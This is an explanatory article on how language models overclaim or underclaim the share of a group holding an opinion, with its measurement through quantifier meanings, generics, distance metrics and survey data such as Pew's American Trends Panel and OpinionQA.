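# How language models overstate what groups believe, and how to measure it

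## What the error is

People ask large language models what Republicans, Catholics or Canadians believe. A model may attribute to the whole group a view that surveys find in only part of it. This is overclaiming, wording that implies a larger share of the group holds the view than surveys show. Underclaiming is wording that implies too small a share. Anyone can check for either error if a sound survey has asked the group the same question.

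The sentence "Republicans think their taxes are too high and Democrats do not" overstates how common this view is among Republicans and understates how common it is among Democrats. *Americans' Tax Views Remain Negative* (Gallup, 2026) reports that in March 2026, 60% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats said the amount they pay in federal income tax was too high. The sentence gets the direction right, since Republicans were 11 points more likely to say this, but four in ten Republicans did not say it and nearly half of Democrats did. Even if the sentence is read as a claim about most members of each party, it is true of Democrats by only about a percentage point. A few weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked about the tax people pay, without singling out income tax, and found that majorities of both Republicans (63%) and Democrats (58%) called it too high.

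A view's prevalence in a group is the share of the group that holds it. A belief distribution gives the share for each possible answer. Among all adults in the Gallup poll, 59% said their taxes were "too high", 37% "about right" and 3% "too low". Most sentences about a group report at most one prevalence. A reader who learns that Democrats "do not" think their taxes are too high can't tell whether they think their taxes are about right or too low.

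### Four forms of the error

The simplest form of the error is a quantifier that is too strong. Quantifiers are words or phrases, such as "some", "many", "most" or "all", that indicate how much of a group a claim covers. For example, "Almost all Republicans think their taxes are too high" is an overstatement because the actual share is six in ten.

A writer can also leave the quantifier out. "Republicans think their taxes are too high" is a generic, a claim about a group with no quantifier, so it doesn't tell the reader what share of Republicans think this. People accept some generics that have many exceptions ("birds fly"), so someone could defend the sentence as true whether the share is 55% or 95%. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026), an automated audit of how models phrase their answers, uses a stricter definition, in which a generalizing statement attributes a trait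 or behavior to all members of a group. The audit looked for a group label, a grammatical form such as the bare plural, and a lasting characteristic that the sentence assigns to the group as a whole. Such statements are not easy to detect. When two people checked a sample of the answers that the judging model had flagged as generalizing, each agreed with only 71% of the flags.

Comparing two groups can lead to a different mistake, which is treating the difference between them as a fact about each group. In January 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether they pay more tax than is fair, given what they get from the federal government. Among Republicans, 69% of conservatives said they do, compared with 61% of moderates and liberals. Among Democrats, the figures were 53% for liberals and 58% for everyone else. Conservative Republicans were more likely than liberal Democrats to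 feel this way, but it would be wrong to write that conservative Republicans feel overtaxed while liberal Democrats are content, because more than half of each group said they pay more than is fair.

In the remaining form of the error, a model extends a finding about the people surveyed to everyone. Fortune (2026) reported a Fox News poll in which about 7 in 10 registered voters said their taxes were too high, alongside Gallup's figure of about 6 in 10 adults. Writing "seven in ten Americans" would misreport the Fox News poll, which covered only registered voters. The two polls may also differ for other reasons, so the ten-point gap doesn't measure the effect of registration. Dates matter in the same way. In 2023, 71% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats answered "too high" in Gallup's poll, a 30-point gap that had shrunk to 11 points by 2026. A model that learned the older figures and writes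 in the present tense would describe a divide that has mostly closed.

Generics, or statements without a quantifier, make this kind of overgeneralization easy. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied how people read generic research findings such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople judged the findings more generalizable than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them as more generalizable still.

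Underclaiming is less noticeable because the resulting sentence is usually true. "Some Republicans think their taxes are too high" is true if 60% of Republicans think so, but it would also be true if only 5% did, and a reader may well assume the share is closer to 5%. A model that wrote "some" in front of every group would never overclaim, but users would learn almost nothing from it. A fair test therefore has to count both overclaims and underclaims.

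### Why "probably" does not repair a wrong quantity

A speaker can soften a claim about a group with a quantity hedge, which limits how many people the claim covers ("some Catholics"), or a confidence hedge, which expresses less certainty ("Catholics probably think"). *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) follows Prince and colleagues (1982), who distinguished approximators such as "sort of", which make the content of a statement less exact, from shields such as "I think", which change the speaker's relationship to that content. "According to her estimates" is also a shield, because it makes someone else responsible for the claim. A confidence hedge is a shield, so it leaves the content of the claim unchanged, while a quantity hedge changes it.

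In a poll, about six in ten Republicans said their taxes are too high. The sentence "Republicans probably think their taxes are too high" misstates this result, because "probably" expresses doubt about whether Republicans hold the view, when some do and some don't. Settling that doubt wouldn't correct the error, since "yes, they do" leaves out the four in ten who don't and "no, they don't" leaves out the six in ten who do. A speaker who has seen the poll can say "about six in ten Republicans" without "probably".

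The sentence could be read more charitably as meaning that a Republican picked at random probably thinks so. That is true whether 60% or 95% of Republicans hold the view, so the reader still can't tell what the share is.

Confidence hedges are appropriate when the share itself is uncertain. If the only survey of a group is small or ten years old, "probably about half" describes the evidence well, because "about half" gives an approximate share and "probably" shows that the speaker is unsure of it.

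### Measuring the distance between two distributions

When a model gives percentages, the usual score is total variation distance (TVD). To compute it, take the difference between the model's share and the survey's share for each answer, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

TVD = ½ × Σ |survey share − model share|

Suppose a survey finds 60% in favor and 40% against, and a model puts the split at 80% and 20%. Each share is off by 0.2, so the differences sum to 0.4, and the total variation distance (TVD) is half that sum, 0.2. This means a fifth of the group would have to change their answers to turn one distribution into the other. A TVD of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they share no answers.

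*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) scored models on 59 questions about economic issues from a Pew survey, each with four possible answers, for the general public and six subgroups. Guessing 25% for every answer gave an average TVD of 0.271, so a model that scores around 0.27 on those questions has done no better than someone with no knowledge of the group.

TVD treats all wrong answers alike. Many survey questions have ordered answers, though, and it is a smaller mistake to confuse "strongly agree" with "agree" than with "strongly disagree". Wasserstein distance counts how far apart the answers lie. It is the least total movement, in steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. With invented numbers:

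| Answer | Survey | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Agree | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Disagree | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Strongly disagree | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| TVD from survey | | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wasserstein distance from survey | | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both models misplace a fifth of the group. Model A moves those people one step along the scale (0.2 × 1) and Model B moves them three steps (0.2 × 3).

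Neither measure distinguishes overclaiming from underclaiming. If the true split is 60/40, a model that answers 80/20 and a model that answers 40/60 both have a TVD of 0.2, although only the first overclaims the majority view. A test for overclaiming therefore also needs the signed difference. To apply either measure to a word like "most", someone must first decide what share the word conveys.

### What the model knows, what it writes, what the reader takes

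An error in a sentence about a group can arise at three points, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

A model may give roughly the right percentage when asked directly but fail to convey it in other writing. For example, it could answer "49%" to a direct question about Democrats and taxes and still write, in an essay on the parties, that Democrats are content with what they pay. Readers may also interpret wording differently from how the writer meant it. If a writer uses "many" for 30% and the reader takes it to mean 60%, the reader ends up with the wrong figure even though the writer had the right one.

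A source is well calibrated if what it conveys matches what turns out to be true. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. Quantifier calibration is how closely the percentages readers infer from a model's quantifiers, such as "most", match the percentages surveys find. If readers take "most" to mean about 75%, but the views a model attributes to "most" of a group are held by 55% on average, the model overstates how common those views are by about 20 percentage points. Measuring this requires data on how readers interpret quantifiers as well as surveys of what groups believe.

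*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) makes a similar division, separating a model's internal confidence from the confidence its words express and the confidence people perceive in them. Its review of earlier work reports that models' expressions of confidence often do not track their internal confidence and can also clash with what human readers expect.

How developers trained a model matters too. They usually train it first only to predict text, which produces a base model. Then they train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which produces a post-trained model. The chat assistants most people use are post-trained.

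Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the two kinds. When they asked Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a post-trained model, directly for the percentages, its average TVD was 0.185. They then had it answer each question 100 times as a member of the group and counted the answers, and the TVD rose to 0.427, far worse than giving every option 25%. Its base counterpart scored 0.223 and 0.274 on the same two tests. The post-trained model could state the shares fairly well, but its simulated respondents did not reflect them, so it is risky to infer one ability from the other.

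*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models simulating survey respondents consistently overestimated how common the main opinion was within a subgroup, often to an extreme degree. Such results are only indirect evidence of overclaiming, because they come from counts of simulated answers and not from sentences containing "most" or "some".

### People misjudge groups too

Models learn from human writing, and people are poor at estimating what share of a group holds a belief. In *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) surveyed 1,000 Americans through YouGov in March 2015 and asked what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to certain groups. These questions were about who the supporters are, not what they believe, but both kinds of question require estimating a share of a group.

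| Group | Average estimate | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are union members | 39.3% | 10.5% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 31.7% | 6.3% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 28.7% | 8.7% |
| Democrats who are Black | 41.9% | 23.9% |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 38.2% | 2.2% |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 41.6% | 34.3% |
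| Republicans who live in the South | 40.4% | 35.7% |

Ahler and Sood report an average overestimate of 342%. The rare groups raise this average considerably, because an error of a modest number of percentage points is a large multiple of a small true share. The errors range from about 5 percentage points for Southerners to 36 for high earners. Respondents made larger errors about the opposing party than about their own. For seven of the eight groups, the people who followed political news most closely made the largest errors.

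Ahler and Sood ran a further experiment to test whether respondents were venting dislike or were just bad with percentages. A bonus for accurate answers made no difference. Requiring the shares to add up to 100 reduced the average error of 23 points by about 2. It also revealed underestimates, all for groups that do not fit the party's image. For example, respondents thought that 42% of Democrats were white, when 60% were.

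The error likely arises because people confuse what is distinctive of a group with what is common in it. Psychologists express distinctiveness as a ratio, the share of the group that has a trait divided by the share of a comparison group that has it. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, give the example of red hair. About 10% of people of Irish descent have it, against less than 2% of people worldwide. The ratio is above 5, so the trait comes readily to mind, even though most people of Irish descent don't have it. When Jeoung and colleagues asked language models to place the American parties on the scales of a national election survey, the models often exaggerated the parties' positions more than human respondents did.

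These errors can do harm because they hide the minority within a group and make opponents look more uniform and more extreme than they are. In *Generically partisan*, Novoa, Echelbarger and colleagues (2023) proposed that broad generalizations, like those expressed by generics such as "Democrats favor affirmative action", may partly explain why Americans think the public is more polarized than it is. In a 2015 poll of Californians, Ahler and Sood found that the respondents with the most inflated picture of who Democrats are attributed liberal positions to an additional 13% of Democrats, compared with the least biased respondents. Because this was only a correlation, they also ran experiments, in which partisans who learned the true make-up of the other party came to see its supporters as less extreme and felt less distant from them.

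## Decide how many people each wording claims

A sentence like "most Democrats think their taxes are too high" can count as accurate or as an overclaim, depending on what percentage a tester takes "most" to mean.

### What quantifiers mean in logic

Linguists commonly treat a quantifier as a relation between two sets, which here are the members of a group and the people who hold a view. "Some Catholics agree" is true if at least one person belongs to both sets. "All Catholics agree" is true if every Catholic is among the people who agree. "Most" compares two counts, as Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, set out:

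"Most P are Q" is true if |P ∩ Q| > |P − Q|

P is the group, Q is the set of people who hold the view, and the bars mean the number of members in a set. The sentence is true if more Catholics agree than don't, so 51 out of 100 is enough.

The cutoffs for "many" and "few" depend on the context. If 20% of the passengers on a flight fall ill, that is many, but if 20% of them arrive with their luggage, that is few.

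These definitions give the least that a sentence commits its speaker to. "Some Catholics agree" is true whether 1% or 100% of Catholics agree. But a speaker who knew that all Catholics agreed would normally have said "all", so listeners usually take "some" to mean "some but not all". Linguists call this kind of inference a scalar implicature. It matters for testing because, under a purely logical reading, "some" is wrong only when nobody in the group holds the view, so we would almost never find an error.

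### The percentages people attach to the words

Li, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models*, built a dataset called QuRe that pairs quantifiers with percentages. They collected Wikipedia sentences that contain a percentage and asked crowd workers to replace the figure with one of 15 words, changing the meaning as little as possible. Three workers handled each sentence, and the finished dataset has 744 sentences. Averaging the percentages that each word replaced gives a rough value for that word.

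| Word | Logical reading | Average percentage it replaced | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Every member | 89% | 9 points |
| Generally | None fixed | 73% | 21 points |
| Most | More than half | 69% | 19 points |
| Some | At least one | 23% | 19 points |
| Few | Below a threshold that varies | 7% | 9 points |

People use "some" more narrowly than logic requires. Workers wrote it in place of figures averaging 23%, though logically it can describe anything up to 100%. They used "all" more loosely than logic allows, writing it in place of figures averaging 89%, so they were willing to use it when there were exceptions.

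The workers often disagreed about the right word. Their agreement on quantifiers was 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spread for "most" also shows this disagreement, since one standard deviation (19 points) either side of 69% covers 50% to 88%.

The 69% figure comes from workers who saw a percentage and picked a word for it. A test for overclaiming needs the reverse, the percentage a reader infers from the word. The two can differ, partly because the average depends on which percentages occur in Wikipedia. If its articles contained many percentages in the nineties and few in the fifties, "most" would have a higher average even if the workers followed the same rule. The sentences also cover topics such as the fat in coconut milk and the ethnic makeup of a neighborhood, rather than opinions.

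Li and colleagues also asked 25 crowd workers what percentage, or range of percentages, each word stands for, in steps of ten points. The workers gave wider ranges for "few", "some" and "most" than for "no" and "all". They took "few" to mean about 10% to 30%, which barely overlapped with "most", while "some" was closer to "few" than to "most". Readers who see "some Republicans" are therefore likely to assume it means a minority.

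### How a listener can get from a word to a percentage

Li and colleagues also built a model of the listener, which shows why "some" comes out so low. It uses a language model trained to score how strongly one sentence implies another. The obvious approach is to take "some apples are red" and score how strongly it implies "10% of apples are red", "20% of apples are red" and so on. Li and colleagues call this the literal listener:

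L₀(percentage | word) ∝ how strongly the word sentence implies the percentage sentence

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the scores still have to be scaled to add up to 1. This approach works poorly because "some apples are red" doesn't imply any particular percentage. For "few", "some" and "most", no percentage reached an average score of 0.1 out of 1.

The better approach turns the question around and imagines a speaker who knows the percentage and is choosing a word. "30% of apples are red" does imply "some apples are red", so the language model can score that direction more reliably:

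S₀(word | percentage) ∝ how strongly the percentage sentence implies the word sentence

The pragmatic listener then works backward from the word to the percentages that would have led a speaker to choose it, and weights each one by how likely it was before anyone spoke:

L₁(percentage | word) ∝ S₀(word | percentage) × P(percentage)

Suppose, for example, that the share of a group that agrees is 30%, 70% or 100%, each equally likely, and that a speaker picks at random among the words that are true.

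| Share who agree | True words | Chance the speaker says "some" | Listener's probability after hearing "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | some | 1 | 55% |
| 70% | some, most | 1/2 | 27% |
| 100% | some, most, all | 1/3 | 18% |

"Some" is true in every row, so a literal listener would learn nothing from it and expect an average of 67%. The pragmatic listener expects 54%, because at the higher shares the speaker would often have used a stronger word. After hearing "most", the same listener rules out a share of 30% and expects 82%.

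The last term in the formula, the listener's prior expectation, matters a lot for opinions because hardly any view is unanimous in a large group. If the listener gives 100% only a one in ten chance and splits the rest evenly between 30% and 70%, the share they infer from "most" drops from 82% to 74%. Li and colleagues computed this term from the literal listener's scores and how often each word occurs in English, without using knowledge of the topic.

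With this method, their best language model gave ranges of 0–30% for "few", 10–50% for "some" and 60–100% for "most", close to those from the 25 workers. It did less well on individual QuRe sentences, where its top guess fell within the correct range 25% of the time, against 24% for the literal listener and 8% for random guessing. The gain over the literal listener was larger, from 21.7 to 26.3 out of 100, when Li and colleagues measured how far the guessed range overlapped the correct one. The method gives a good approximate range for each word, but it is too inaccurate on individual sentences to replace asking readers.

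Even the pragmatic listener's range for "most", 60–100%, may be too low. In one comparison, Li and colleagues showed people the sentence "most owls live in forests", and about two-thirds preferred a range of 80–100% to the listener's. Some of them may have been answering from what they know about owls, which is a reason to collect readers' percentages for sentences about opinions.

### Which words models choose for a proportion

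A model's use of quantifiers can differ from people's. Montero and colleagues showed five models and 240 people pictures of black squares and white circles and asked them to complete the sentence "___ objects are squares" with "a few", "some", "many" or "most". They ran the test in six languages, with 40 people in each. They also asked for the approximate percentage of squares, which helps separate counting errors from unusual word use. A model that reports 50% when 80% of the objects are squares has miscounted, whatever word it picks.

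Montero and colleagues compared each word with the percentage that the same respondent had reported. GPT-4o used "most" for nearly the whole range of percentages, and the middle half of its uses fell between 40% and 70%. It therefore often used "most" for shares it had reported as below half, which violates even the logical definition of the word.

The other models were less erratic but still differed from people. People used "most" more often for 91–100% than for any other band, in every language. The reasoning models o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, which were trained to reason at length before answering, used it most often for a band somewhere between 51% and 70%. The models without that training used it most often for 51–60%. People also used "many" for a much wider range than the reasoning models did. The middle half of people's uses ran from 40% to 80%, compared with 30% to 50% for the reasoning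 models.

Part of the difference over "most" may come from the short list of words, which had no "all" or "almost all". People who saw a picture almost entirely of squares had no stronger word than "most". QuRe offered stronger words, and its average for "most" was lower. But the models had the same four options as the people, so the list alone can't explain why the models favored lower percentages.

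If models used "most" this way in writing about groups, they would overclaim without breaking any rule of logic. But Montero and colleagues tested models on pictures, not opinions. A picture of squares shows the model the proportion, whereas a model writing about Catholics has to recall or guess it. The models they tested are also at least one generation old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

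### Why people accept "birds lay eggs"

Generics are harder to code because they contain no quantifier. People accept "birds lay eggs", although most birds don't, since males never do and young females don't yet. They accept "lions have manes" but not "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. If a generic were true only when more than half of the kind had the property, "birds lay eggs" and "lions have manes" would both be false.

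Such a rule does fit many generics. Linguists have traditionally analyzed generics as containing a silent quantifier that means roughly "most" or "generally", and Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, note that most generics in real use describe a majority. But people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" even though fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do, and they reject "humans are over three years old" even though nearly all humans are.

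One explanation is that people compare a group with similar groups. Egg-laying is much more common among birds than among mammals, and no other big cat has a mane, whereas about half the members of most species are male. If so, people can accept a generic about a property that is uncommon in the group, as long as it is even rarer in the others.

Another explanation is that people accept a generic when the property is characteristic of the kind. Laying eggs is how birds reproduce, so it is part of being a bird, whereas being over three just happens to be true of most humans at any moment. This also explains why people reject "Canadians are right-handed", since right-handedness is common in Canada but has nothing to do with being Canadian.

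The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie (2008) added that people need very little evidence to accept a generic about a dangerous or striking property, such as carrying malaria. In her view, generics express the mind's default way of generalizing and are not statistical claims. Rachel Sterken (2015) argued instead that a generic makes a different generalization in each context, much as "that" picks out a different object each time someone uses it. On either view, "Catholics oppose the death penalty" has no fixed percentage for a tester to look up, so the tester has to find out what readers conclude from it.

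#### Putting prevalence and contrast together

Ryu and colleagues (2022) measured how people combine prevalence with contrast. One group of participants rated how acceptable each generic was, from −3 ("definitely reject") to +3 ("definitely accept"). Others estimated prevalence by answering questions such as "Suppose you encounter a duck X. How likely is it that X lays eggs?" They also answered the reverse question: if a bird lays eggs, how likely is it to be a duck? Psychologists call the answer to that one cue validity, and here it ran from −3 to +3. For the 64 generics that described a feature, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, report the rule that fit people's answers:

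A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is acceptability, P is prevalence from 0 to 100, and C is cue validity. The last term means that contrast counts for less as prevalence rises, which is clearer with some values filled in:

| Prevalence | Acceptability if the property is a poor cue (C = −1) | Acceptability if the property is a good cue (C = +2) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.0 | +0.9 |
| 57% | −0.1 | +1.7 |
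| 90% | +1.5 | +2.3 |

A generic can be acceptable when only 20% of a kind has the property, if the property is a good cue to the kind. If it is a poor cue, the generic can fall slightly short of acceptable even at 57%. The rule comes from sentences about things like ducks, cars and mosquitoes, so the table illustrates how prevalence and cue strength trade off but doesn't predict how people would judge a sentence about Democrats.

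Leslie argued that people reject generics when the exceptions have a positive alternative property. People reject "lions are male" because the exceptions are female, but they accept "birds lay eggs" because male birds don't reproduce in some other way. A Democrat who doesn't favor a policy usually opposes it, so by Leslie's argument people should be strict about generics that attribute opinions to groups.

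### What people do with generics about parties

In practice people judge generics leniently, as Novoa and colleagues found in three studies of generics about American political parties. In the first, 417 participants estimated what share of each party held various views and judged generics about those views. They greatly overestimated how far apart the parties were. They also endorsed a generic about a party as long as they thought the view was more common there than in the other party, even when they thought well under half of the party held it.

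The clearest evidence comes from views that participants estimated 20–30% of a party held. They accepted the generic 56% of the time for the party where the view was more common, and 15% for the other party. The estimated prevalence was the same in both cases, so the contrast between the parties accounts for the gap. Someone who thinks a quarter of Democrats and fewer Republicans hold a view is more likely than not to agree that "Democrats" hold it.

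In the second study, which tested memory, 928 participants read statements attributed to political figures, some with a quantifier and some without, and later recalled them. They tended to recall the statements as generics whatever the original wording, so "many Republicans" became "Republicans". This is a problem for any coding that assumes readers remember the quantifier, because some may remember a generic even when a model's output included one.

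In the third study, 422 participants received new political information, and generics led them to judge the parties more polarized than other wordings did. Across the studies, small distortions build on each other. People are willing to say "Democrats favor it" when only a minority of Democrats do, they forget quantifiers that would have limited the claim, and they infer a large difference between the parties from the generic that remains.

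Earlier psychology studies found a similar mismatch outside politics, summed up in the title of a 2010 paper by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*. Peters and colleagues report that undergraduates in such studies took generics to refer to almost all members of a kind. People who accept that ducks lay eggs will even agree that "all ducks lay eggs." A speaker can therefore be willing to use a generic when it applies to a much smaller share of a group than a listener will infer.

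### Readers differ in how broadly they take a generic

Peters and colleagues wrote each of 18 research findings from psychology and medicine in three ways: as a generic ("statins reduce..."), in the past tense ("statins reduced..."), and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They asked 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two chatbots to rate how broadly each finding applied, from 1 ("only to the people studied") to 5 ("all people").

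| Reader | Difference from laypeople in rating generics, on the 5-point scale |
|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 |

The gap between biomedical researchers and DeepSeek is about one point on a scale that spans four. A tester who used a model to decide how broadly to read a generic would therefore tend to get a broader reading than most people have, while asking scientists would tend to give a narrower one. Other experts, including scholars in the humanities, did not differ significantly from laypeople.

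Across all readers, putting a finding in the past tense lowered its rating by 0.36 points, and hedging it with "might" lowered the rating by 0.30. The effect of hedging is surprising because "might" is only a confidence hedge, but readers apparently treat a less confident claim as a narrower one too. A coding based on readers' judgments should therefore test confidence hedges rather than assume that "Catholics probably think" conveys the same share of Catholics as "Catholics think".

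Peters and colleagues also asked which wording best reports a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Only 6% of the human participants chose the bare generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it is direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek, like the human participants, mostly preferred "the study suggests". ChatGPT-5's preference fits Peters and Chin-Yee's earlier finding that models turn qualified claims into generics when they summarize research. But the ratings concern scientific results, and a 5-point scale of breadth doesn't convert into the percentage of a group that holds an opinion.

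### Why models accept generics

Models learn from text that people write, so they might accept generics for the same reasons people do. Abassy and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with twelve models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. They used the 84 generics from Ryu and colleagues' study and another 732 from web pages and Reddit. For each generic, they asked each model how acceptable it was and then asked separately about prevalence, cue validity and other possible reasons.

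The models traded off prevalence against contrast much as people do, though less clearly, and they favored properties that are characteristic of the kind. They identified carrying malaria as striking, but this did not make them more likely to accept the sentence. Whether they accepted a sentence depended most on whether they rated it factually accurate. Much of the influence of prevalence and contrast seemed to come through these ratings, since the models rated sentences about common or characteristic properties as more accurate. However, they also rejected up to a quarter of the sentences they had rated accurate.

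Ratings alone show only that two answers are correlated. Abassy and colleagues therefore also changed the internal states of six smaller models while the models processed a sentence. Shifts in the directions associated with accuracy, prevalence and contrast each raised the acceptability rating more than a random shift of the same size. This is stronger evidence that the models use these factors, though it covers only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

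The models judged generalizations about people more strictly than those about ducks. They agreed that most engineers are male, but rated "engineers are male" as inaccurate and as claiming too much. All twelve, on average, rejected generalizations about people more often than the rule for prevalence and contrast predicts. Human participants showed the same tendency, but less strongly. Models that reject such sentences when asked to judge them may still write them, since judging and writing are different tasks. The study also did not include sentences about a group's opinions, and Abassy and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to generics about social groups.

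Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues tested 970 generics from ordinary text without asking the models any questions. They placed "all", "most" or "some" in front of each generic and calculated which word made the rest of the sentence easiest for a model to predict. For "tigers have stripes", they compared how predictable "stripes" was after "all tigers have", "most tigers have" and "some tigers have". About 40% of the generics fit best with "all", 40% with "most" and 18% with "some", so no single percentage suits all the generics in everyday writing.

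They also applied the method to stereotypes. "All" was usually the best fit for negative stereotypes in the bare form ("Catalans are..."), while "most" usually fit positive ones best. Rewriting the negative stereotypes about real groups to begin with "people who are Catalan" shifted the best fit toward "some". Coding every sentence without a quantifier as a "generic" loses information, because these sentences can imply different shares depending on how they name the group and whether the claim is flattering.

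### A threshold or a distribution of readers' answers

There are two practical ways to make a word checkable against a survey. A tester can set a threshold for each word, such as "more than 50%" for "most", and count a claim as accurate if the survey figure meets it. Or the tester can ask a sample of readers what percentage each word conveys and keep the whole distribution of their answers.

Suppose a survey finds that 57% of Catholics hold a view, and a model writes that "most Catholics" hold it. The result depends on what the tester takes "most" to mean:

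| Value for "most" | Where it comes from | Result at 57% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Logical definition | Accurate |
| 60–100% | Listener model of Li and colleagues | Overclaim by at least 3 points |
| 69% | Average for writers in QuRe | Overclaim by 12 points |
| 91–100% | People's commonest use in Montero and colleagues | Overclaim by at least 34 points |

None of these values comes from people reading sentences about opinions, which is the evidence the test really needs. With such data the calculation would look like this. Suppose 100 readers see "most Catholics hold this view" and estimate the share (the numbers are invented):

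| Reader's estimate | Readers |
|---|---|
| 51–60% | 15 |
| 61–70% | 25 |
| 71–80% | 30 |
| 81–90% | 20 |
| 91–100% | 10 |

If we take the middle of each band as roughly 55%, 65% and so on, the average estimate is 73.5%. The true figure is 57%, so the sentence overstates the share by 16.5 points. Of the 100 readers, 85 estimated a figure above 60%.

A threshold is transparent and takes little work to apply, two coders will nearly always agree on the result, and a model's developer can't object that readers misunderstood a true sentence. But it treats "most" as fully accurate at both 51% and 99% and as wrong at 50%, even though survey error is often larger than one percentage point. For "some", a threshold needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, or it will never detect an underclaim. Logic doesn't provide that upper limit, and for "many" it provides neither limit.

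Asking readers what percentage each wording implies solves these problems because it gives a size and a direction for each error. It is better to keep the whole distribution of answers than only the average. If some readers take "many" to mean 40% and others 80%, an average of 60% describes almost none of them. However, someone has to collect the data, and the answers will depend on the topic, the readers and the other wordings they are shown. Readers should judge views whose true prevalence they are unlikely to know, because otherwise they may report what they already believe about the group instead of how they understood the sentence.

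For a test of overclaiming, the distribution of readers' percentages is the better main measure, since overclaiming is about what wording conveys. The threshold is still worth recording because it separates false claims from misleading ones. Calling 40% "most" is false on any reading, while calling 57% "most" is true but likely to mislead. A developer would probably want to know which of these a model does more often. If the tester stores the exact wording with each result, others can recompute the scores using different values.

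### How to code a bare generic

Any threshold for "Catholics hold this view" can misjudge the claim. Under Pawar and colleagues' "all members" definition, almost every generic about an opinion would be an overclaim, because almost no opinion is unanimous. Even "Catholics believe in God" would count as an error, because a few don't. A threshold of more than half would accept "Catholics hold this view" when 57% of Catholics hold it, although a reader might take the sentence to mean nearly all of them do.

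A third option is to follow what people accept and count the generic as accurate if the view is more common among Catholics than in some other group. This matches how people talk, but the test would then miss the error it is meant to find. A model that used generics as loosely as Novoa and colleagues' participants accepted them would sound natural but mislead anyone who took a party's name to mean most of its members.

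It is better to code a generic, like any other wording, by the percentages readers infer from it than by whether people find the sentence acceptable. Readers should see generics about opinions, because sentences about ducks or statins are poor guides to how people read sentences about parties and churches. They should see these generics alone and in comparisons such as "Catholics hold this view and Protestants do not", since a contrast may change the share they infer.

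Until someone has collected those data, a tester can run the analysis twice. In the first run, the tester codes every bare generic as "more than half", the most generous reading that still makes it a claim about the group as a whole. In the second, the tester codes it as about 95%, following the finding that undergraduates took generics to cover almost all members of a kind. At 57%, the sentence about Catholics is accurate in the first run and overclaims by 38 points in the second. If a model scores badly in both runs, the finding doesn't depend on how generics work. If it scores badly only in the second, the tester should say that the result depends on how readers interpret generics, which is still an open question.

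Evaluators should also report generics separately from "most" and "all". Otherwise a model could improve its score by dropping its quantifiers. Separate results also show how often models use generics, which makes it easier to judge whether they should use them at all.

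## Get the true percentages from surveys

Surveys can show what share of a group actually holds a view, but a tester has to match the survey to the claim and watch for inaccurate surveys.

### The American Trends Panel

Many tests of language models rely on the American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 adults in the United States who regularly answer surveys for Pew Research Center. According to Pew's *The American Trends Panel*, the Center picks home addresses at random from the Postal Service's master list and writes to them, so nobody can volunteer. In each household, it asks the adult with the next birthday to complete a survey and then invites that person to join the panel. Members answer online or by phone, in English or Spanish.

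Most people decline to take surveys. In April 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) got answers from 95% of the panel members it invited to a survey. But only 12% of the people it contacted to recruit the panel had answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited to the panel had joined, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%.

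People who answer surveys differ from people who don't, so Pew gives each respondent a weight, a number that sets how much that person's answers count. The weight starts from the person's chance of selection. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the adult population on traits such as age, education, race, region, religion, party and vote in the 2024 election, and trims the most extreme weights so that a few people can't dominate the results. Weighting can only correct for the traits Pew uses, so if people who join panels hold different opinions from otherwise similar people who don't, some of that difference will remain.

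For each survey, Pew publishes the dates, sample sizes, weighting method and margins of error. It also releases individual answers with their weights, after removing details that could identify respondents. This lets a tester calculate percentages for groups that Pew's reports don't mention.

### How OpinionQA turned the panel into a test set

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from 15 of the panel's surveys from 2017 to 2021. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics such as guns, privacy and trust in science, along with the answers of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, religion, church attendance, income and party.

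For each question and group, the dataset gives a belief distribution. The share for an answer is the total weight of the group members who chose it, divided by the total weight of all the members who answered:

share = Σ weights of members who chose the answer / Σ weights of members who answered

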